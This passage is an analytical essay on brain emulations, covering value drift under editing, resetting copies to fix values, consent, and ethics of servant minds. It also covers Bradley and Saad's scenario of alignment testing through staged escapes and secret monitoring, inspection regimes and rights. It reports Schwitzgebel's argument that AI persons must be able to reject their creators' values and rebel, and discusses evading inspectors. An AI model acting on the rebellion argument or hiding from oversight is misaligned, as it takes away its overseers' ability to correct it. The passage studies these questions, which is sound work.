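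People can also have preferences that don't fit together. An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, is an agent whose choices all fit one consistent way of scoring outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. *Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it "almost a theorem" that such an agent is stable when it can modify itself. There are many exceptions, including agents under social pressure to become something different, as most employees would be. An agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser, such as an ordinary person, is under pressure to turn itself into one.

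That pressure doesn't determine which values the agent ends up with. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could travel in circles for ever, paying for every trip and never ending up better off. Reversing any one of the three preferences would solve the problem, but each reversal puts a different city on top. Reversing the first puts New York there, the second Chicago, and the third Memphis. A negotiator whose honesty conflicts with its ambition could likewise become consistent by giving up either one.

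Which motive an emulated mind would choose to remove may depend on when someone asks. A negotiator that refuses to lie might want to lose that scruple just after a liar has beaten it to a big contract, but be proud of having kept it a week later. An ordinary person's conscience usually recovers from a bad week, whereas an edit made during that week could permanently remove motives that were only temporarily weaker. A firm with saved states of the mind could restore one from a time when it was likely to agree to the edit.

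### Holding values still

Frequently resetting copies to the same saved states could also prevent drift, because no copy would run long enough for its motives to change much. Shulman thinks a government could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of such copies, made from a few saved states, and could assign one to watch each resident.

Shulman notes that resetting copies could preserve good or bad values. Such copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". An ordinary dictatorship depends on officials who age, lose faith in the cause and have to train successors. A dictator who could reset every official each evening would have much less to fear from officials changing their minds. Salamon counts totalitarianism among the stable states the world could end up in, but thinks that a world with emulations would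 not itself be stable.

Fixed values could do harm even without a dictator. If a slaveholder in 1850 had owned saved states of his overseers, and his heirs had kept using them, the same overseers could still be at work today. They would never have heard the arguments that changed people's minds about slavery, or they would have forgotten them each day when they were reset to the saved state.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that values would be easy to keep fixed. He suggests that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no storage and could be copied unchanged into every part of a large system. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that a large mind's values can be separated from the rest of it in this way. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

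A reset avoids this difficulty because it restores the whole mind, values included. Hanson's objection is stronger when the owner wants copies to keep what they learn. A negotiator that spends a subjective year in the steel trade learns whom to trust and what steel traders consider fair, and its owner may not be able to keep the first without the second.

The owner could reduce the problem by occasionally retraining one master copy and starting all the others from it. Suppose the owner retrains the master once a subjective month, and each retraining preserves 99.9 per cent of the remaining commitments. After ten subjective years, or 120 retrainings, about 89 per cent of the original commitments would be left. The billions of short-lived copies would not add to the drift, because the owner would have deleted them.

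Hanson also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, and that people already seem well adapted to this. He therefore expects that making emulations more like a perfect team would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. This could give a firm with competitors a good reason to let its workers' values vary. But a singleton has no rivals and could get by with slower-witted officials, so Hanson's objection is weakest against the outcome that Shulman calls appalling.

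A commenter on Hanson's post thought that a superorganism's members needn't share all their values, as long as they put its orders above their own lives. If so, an owner would only have to test for that disposition. Obedience might then stay fixed for centuries while kindness and honesty drifted.

### Who approves the edit, and who holds the original

Saved states offer a version of Alexander's remedy that Gandhi didn't have. Instead of relying on a friend, he could save a state of himself before the first pill, and somebody could run a copy of it whenever he was offered another. The copy would approve the first five pills and refuse the sixth, however the current Gandhi felt. It would have to judge the total change since the beginning, because if it considered each pill separately, as a loss of only 1 per cent, it might approve all hundred.

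Asking a saved version of the original mind to approve edits would work badly if the firm controlled that version. The firm could describe the edit misleadingly, keep asking fresh copies until one agreed, or replace the original with a more accommodating version. An independent keeper might prevent this, but the original could still be out of date. A negotiator saved before some new kind of fraud existed might not see why it should accept an edit that helped it notice the fraud.

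Values are most likely to drift where the latest version approves each edit and nobody compares that version with an early one. They are likely to stay close to the original where the original can veto edits, or where the owner keeps starting fresh copies from a master they seldom update. If the owner both holds the saved states and approves the edits, the emulation's values could drift or stay stable, depending on what the owner wants at the time. For example, a firm might keep an emulated negotiator loyal but let the negotiator's scruples weaken.

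One compromise would be to give the original and the latest version each a veto over edits. The negotiator could then change in ways both accepted, such as losing a prejudice its original self had always been ashamed of. But it would keep any fault the original mistook for a virtue, and the latest version could veto repairs.

Shulman recommends careful selection, testing and cultivation to steer the character of early emulations towards benevolence. How much that would achieve depends on which of these arrangements follows. If every edit removes 1 per cent of the donor's remaining commitments and nobody repairs the loss, less than 1 per cent of them would be left after 500 edits, however kind the donor was. If owners keep values fixed, the choice of the first saved state could affect how a lineage treats people for as long as anyone runs it.

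## Could consent, law or institutions protect an emulation's scruples?

Suppose the firm finally edits its negotiator to obey orders, and a journalist asks the negotiator how it feels about the change. It says it is glad, because it used to argue with its manager and life is calmer now. The answer is sincere, but the edit may have produced the gladness along with the obedience.

### Three ways to ask permission

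The firm could ask for approval before the edit, ask for it afterwards, or ask an unedited copy that has watched the edited negotiator at work. How much an approval is worth depends on how much likelier it is when the edit is good than when it is bad. Let *G* mean that the negotiator had good reason to accept the edit, *B* that it didn't, and *A* that whoever the firm asks approves. Bayes' rule gives:

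$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid B)}$$

If an edit is equally likely to be good or bad, and an obedient negotiator approves of 99 per cent of good edits and 97 per cent of bad ones, its approval raises the chance that the edit was good from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. Approval from an unedited copy that approves of 90 per cent of good edits and 20 per cent of bad ones would raise it to about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but an edit that creates obedience will usually also create approval of obedience, so asking afterwards is nearly useless. An objection from the obedient negotiator would be much more informative, because it would lower the chance that the edit was good to 25 per cent.

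Before the edit, the negotiator still has its own values, but it has to guess at the result because nobody can tell it exactly what a crude change will do. The firm may describe the edit too favorably, or make clear that it deletes negotiators who refuse. The negotiator would also be agreeing on behalf of a somewhat different mind, which might have to live with the edit for decades.

An unedited copy can judge an edit's results by the original values. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which someone gives trusted agents the power to reverse changes to their mind if the agents think the person wouldn't have approved beforehand. An emulation could give its unedited copy this power for a fixed period. The copy would need an independent keeper, for the reasons given in the last section. Running it for one day in every hundred would add about 1 per cent to the negotiator's costs, which could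 be all that a lineage near subsistence can spare.

Reversing an edit can also do harm. By the time the copy objects, the edited negotiator may have lived for months and want to stay as it is. Changing it back would be another edit without consent, and a reset would erase those months. A short trial period would reduce this harm but would miss faults that develop slowly.

Even ideal consent would protect only the mind that gives it. An ambitious negotiator might ask the firm to remove its scruple about bluffing and be delighted with the result, and an unedited copy might support the change. The edit would then pass all three tests, but a supplier whom the negotiator later bluffed with an invented price quotation would not have consented to it.

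### Would a happy servant have a complaint?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to make somebody who wants to serve. Steve Petersen is the best-known defender of doing so. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, summarise his view as holding that a creator has done nothing wrong if the artificial servants enjoy their work and their desires are strong and coherent enough to survive careful reflection. They would be like a human employee who likes washing dishes and is glad to be paid for it.

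Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a cow from a Douglas Adams novel, which has a human-like mind and introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day. It wants to become steak and is offended when somebody orders a salad. They accept that the cow may well be happy, but they blame its designers for making it lack self-respect, because it thinks its life matters less than a stranger's dinner. They make a similar complaint about an imaginary robot butler who adopts every wish of his owner. The butler's preferences have to be inconsistent wherever the owner's are, and if there is only one life vest, the owner will get it.

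Schwitzgebel and Garza find another case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that wakes up already longing to fly into the sun for science, and it makes the flight in ecstasy. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other lives, becomes a solar scientist and makes the same flight. By then the two could be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is freer because it had a chance to choose something else. They conclude that if an AI has a human-like ability to reflect on its values, its designers should give it time to explore and perhaps change them.

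An emulation remembers its donor's childhood. Someone who loves serving others after thirty years of ordinary life, and volunteers for a scan, resembles Second Probe. Running copies of such a person is easier to defend than editing a reluctant one, because the edit discards what the reluctant person learned from their own life. The willing donor's copies would still need a way to leave, because a million of them may have to live with a choice the donor made once.

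Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, arguing that nobody should design an AI with human-like moral standing to be safe or aligned. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. His reason is that a person with self-respect must be able to reject a creator's values and rebel against oppression, violently if necessary.

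This doesn't rule out humble work. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a graduate who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since the 1980s and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Cam serves people all day, but he respects himself, so he would quit if conditions turned bad and wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody wanted it. Schwitzgebel also thinks a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but would be making a mistake to die to spare a comrade a 5 per cent risk of death. A perfectly aligned AI would make both sacrifices.

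A defender of creating happy servants can answer that the servants would otherwise never exist. Schwitzgebel responds with two parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine to save money. The child might prefer this to never being born, but the parents still act wrongly. Most people find this persuasive, but Schwitzgebel admits that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, would probably like a world full of delighted servants, and he doesn't expect to convince them. He also allows an exception if creating one safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

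The argument from self-respect works much better against making an emulation docile than against making it ruthless. A negotiator that has lost its scruple about lying may still think highly of itself and be ready to resign. The case against removing that scruple has to rest on the harm to suppliers or on how the firm removed it.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask whether there is something wrong with engineering a mind's preferences to secure its consent, even if the outcome is good. They give two reasons to worry less about digital minds than about genetically engineered children. Programmers may have no obvious default, so they have to choose some preferences. They may also be able to build a digital mind without hidden wishes that conflict with the engineered ones. Neither reason applies well to emulations, because the donor's own motives are an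 obvious default and an edited human mind may keep plenty of hidden wishes.

### What it takes to make a mind safe

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making a mind safe could seriously wrong it. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she will never threaten humanity, its engineers trick her into thinking she has escaped, then offer her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also induce fear or stress when she has unwanted thoughts, until the thoughts stop.

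The engineers continue this for about 10 million subjective years before a limited release, and 10 billion before a general one. Emma comes to hold her values deeply, and they feel like her own. Bradley and Saad add that when she begins to believe it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief.

They list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Several of these are also standard safety measures. For example, engineers have to watch Emma secretly to learn how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching.

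Her consent can't put this right either. OpenMind would need it before starting the process that makes her willing to give it. Consent should also be informed, but the tests work only if she doesn't know the truth. Her mind changes so much during the process that if she agrees at one stage, she may not agree at the next. Because the treatment isn't mainly for her benefit, Bradley and Saad would want unusually strong evidence that she had agreed, as people do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

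OpenMind might offer to compensate her with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad compare this to free-range meat, since farmers could give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but many customers prefer cheaper meat. Pleasure given to a later copy also can't compensate an earlier one that the engineers deleted. OpenMind might instead argue that if it slowed down, less ethical rivals would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad point out that this excuse is partly self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it adds to the race.

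Doubts about whether Emma is conscious don't remove the problem. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's, 10 billion years of testing her would amount to an expected 100 million years of testing a being with such interests.

Emma is an extreme case, and Bradley and Saad don't offer her as a forecast. She starts as a jumble of thousands of people and spends millions of years in confusion, whereas a faithful copy of one sane adult could skip that stage. But protecting the negotiator's conscience could mean checking that it was still there, and anybody who did that would have to read the negotiator's thoughts, repeatedly deceive it with staged bribes and perhaps delete the copies used in the tests.

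### Drugs for a better conscience

An edit could also make someone more scrupulous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "emulation modulation" to mean adjusting an emulation's motives, with the digital equivalent of drugs or other means, so that it would be safe as it became more intelligent. He left open whether anyone could do this precisely enough.

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that a drug could do this. Other proposals for giving an AI good values try to avoid subtle errors that would matter only in unusual situations, and a drug seems far too imprecise for that. She found it hard to imagine one that would move somebody from wanting roughly the right kind of human happiness to wanting exactly the right kind. She thought that if such a drug existed, people would probably already understand values so well that the whole problem would be minor.

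Her objection is strong if the aim is to perfect the values of a superintelligence, but a regulator who only wants negotiators to lie less could use a cruder method. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to hurt a stranger, and nobody needed a theory of values to achieve that. The risk is that such a change goes too far, and a negotiator who is too reluctant to hurt others might be unable to make a fair low offer because it would disappoint the supplier.

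Any tool that strengthens a scruple can probably weaken it too. Publishing a method for strengthening an emulation's conscience would therefore also show ruthless firms what to change to weaken it.

Bostrom's remedy for imprecision is, roughly, to have emulations check one another. Technicians change a few copies, unmodified colleagues study them, and the change spreads only if the colleagues are satisfied. The less modified emulations keep the power to stop the more modified ones. The technicians don't have to predict exactly what a digital drug will do, as long as someone can recognise a bad result. Unmodified copies should be good at this, since they run at the same speed as the modified ones and know first-hand how the original would have felt about a bribe.

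The checkers would also share the original's blind spots, and after many rounds they would be heavily edited too. The most serious weakness is that the institution's owner decides what they look for. A firm could ask them to report any sign of disloyalty but ignore whether the new version lies to suppliers.

### Getting the first emulations right

Shulman's recommendation to select, test and cultivate benevolent early emulations would be easiest to follow at the start, when there are few minds to check. The developer would detect bad edits by testing. The early emulations could perhaps enforce good rules, as long as they stayed ahead of everyone else. But a developer who spends a year on testing may lose that lead to one who doesn't, and developers may leave a country that requires them to spend that year.

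Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest, on a larger scale, creating a supermajority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold the agreed norms, including when they design the next generation. They mainly want to protect humans and animals in a world where digital minds outnumber them. Such a majority could also police edits, and would be much harder to corrupt than a few officials. But whoever was creating it would have enormous power over what most of the world's minds want.

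In 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Schwitzgebel and Garza are stricter, and advise against creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same consideration as a human. Ethics committees and funders could enforce either rule in universities. A company that needs neither grants nor publications could ignore both rules, and a country that applied them to companies too would slow its own industry. Sandberg's rule would also prevent cruelty to an emulation more easily than corruption of its motives, because an edit that left the negotiator cheerful and dishonest would cause it no pain.

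The order in which technologies arrive may matter too. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were slow enough to make its effects gradual. More tentatively, they thought scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer. Hanson had also argued against delay, because computers keep improving while politicians hesitate, so a later start would be more sudden and give the first few lineages a bigger advantage over latecomers.

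If brains could be scanned before they were understood, owners could make only crude edits to an emulation's scruples for a while, but auditors would be just as ignorant and couldn't recognise a missing scruple in a simulated brain. Nobody could enforce the order of these advances, either. Governments can choose which research to fund, but a country that held back its neuroscience would give up medical progress without stopping research elsewhere.

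### What an inspector would have to find

A law could forbid weakening an emulation's scruples without the approval of an independently held copy. An inspector enforcing it might visit the firm and ask to see the negotiator.

Checking a new copy is easy. Bostrom notes that operators could verify repeatedly that it is identical to the original before they run it. But a mind that has been running for a month has formed new memories, so an inspector would find a huge number of differences from the registered version, most of them not caused by tampering.

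If the software always gives the same result from the same starting point and inputs, the inspector could replay Monday from that morning's saved state, using the recorded experiences, and compare the result with Tuesday morning's state. An unrecorded edit would show up as a mismatch. Each replay would take as much computing as the original day, so the inspector might check only one day in a hundred. An edit made on a single day would then have a 1 per cent chance of discovery. To deter a firm that cared only about money, the fine would have to be more than 100 times its profit from the edit, which many firms couldn't pay.

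A firm could also get the same negotiator legally, by training its existing one to bluff or hiring copies of the poker player. A perfect replay would show nothing wrong. Bostrom similarly argues that it can't be enough to stop minds that care only about multiplying from arising, because some people already have such preferences and their copies would spread.

Security measures would also hinder inspectors. Hanson expected that people might use cryptography to hide illegal copying, and that torture would leave no physical evidence on an emulation. Emulations afraid of pirates might want bodies whose skulls destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, which would keep out inspectors as well.

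Taxes might work better than bans. Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a tax on the use of AI systems that multiplies how many signs of moral status a system shows by how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. Harsh treatment of something that is almost certainly a mere tool would therefore be taxed lightly. The tax would discourage painful or degrading edits, but it wouldn't cover the harm that a contented, unscrupulous negotiator does to suppliers.

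Bostrom would tax the kinds of mind that threaten to crowd out what people value, and subsidise the kinds they want to keep. If losing a scruple adds 5 per cent to a negotiator's output, a subsidy worth 6 per cent of output for negotiators that still have it would more than cancel the advantage. This would work whether rivals lacked the scruple because of an edit, training or a different donor. Firms would also have a reason to welcome inspection, since they would have to prove that their negotiators had the scruple to claim the subsidy. But the subsidy would be expensive, and would depend on auditors who can tell a real scruple from a good imitation.

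### Rights, votes and the power to refuse

Hanson's main proposal in 1994 was to integrate emulations fully into society, letting them live, work, lend and trade under the same institutions as everyone else. He thought it especially unwise to treat them as property. He argued that short people don't revolt and kill tall people because they know blond people might be the next victims, and because some of their best friends are tall. Slaves and segregated minorities have rebelled more often than integrated groups.

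An emulation with legal rights could sue a firm that edited it against its will, so the state wouldn't need to inspect every computer. But the emulation would have to know about the edit and object to it, and the firm could remove the knowledge with a reset or the objection with a docility edit. Someone else, such as a guardian or the keeper of an unedited copy, would need the right to complain on its behalf. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer inside the company that made Emma may be necessary, but such an officer couldn't represent her in the wider political and legal system.

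Hanson's case for integration rests partly on keeping the peace. That part is weakest when owners can edit motives effectively, because an owner who can remove the wish to rebel gets peace without granting any rights. Schwitzgebel's demand that artificial persons be able to rebel therefore also has a practical purpose, since a group that can't refuse anything has very little to bargain with.

Voting rights would raise a similar problem, because an owner could make a million docile copies and tell them how to vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. Equal shares within a lineage would prevent an owner from winning elections by copying, but each of a million copies would have about a millionth of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom also propose judging such rules by whether people would accept them for humans who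 could duplicate themselves as easily.

Lineages might also police their own members. Hanson mentions that every copy could be held responsible for the crimes of any one of them, with insurance to spread the cost of fines. Copies would then have a strong reason to report a relative whose conscience had changed. They would also be liable for crimes committed by a copy that thieves had stolen and edited.

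### Rules that stop at the border

An emulation can travel as data, so a country that protected scruples couldn't easily keep its emulations within its jurisdiction. Bradley and Saad argue that even if OpenMind sold Emma only where she had adequate political representation, she might end up working somewhere she had none. Hanson expected that, without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on emulation would only move its development to another country. A ban on one kind of edit would be even easier to escape.

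A country that bans removing emulations' scruples would lose little where reputation already punishes dishonesty, because the edit isn't profitable there. It would lose a lot where the victims of dishonesty can't retaliate, although those victims need the ban most. A country with a large market could refuse to deal with uncertified emulations from abroad. That would give foreign firms a reason to keep their negotiators honest with its citizens, though not with anyone else.

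Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, which would have no outside rivals to undercut its rules. His definition covers a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a widely shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. A singleton could pay for the subsidies that markets would not provide, because even if a million people all wanted honest minds to exist in the distant future, each would leave it to the others to pay for them. A singleton could also forbid anyone to create agents with "psychopathic tendencies".

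A singleton would still need a way to detect forbidden edits, and it would have the same editing tools as everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. The singleton's inspectors might be emulations, and it could edit their consciences if it found them inconvenient. There would be no rival state to expose it or take in those who fled.

An alliance might be safer than a single ruler in this respect, because each member could keep unedited copies of the others' inspectors and compare them with the ones at work. A government would then find it hard to tamper with its own inspectors unnoticed, but the arrangement would fail if all the members wanted the same edit.
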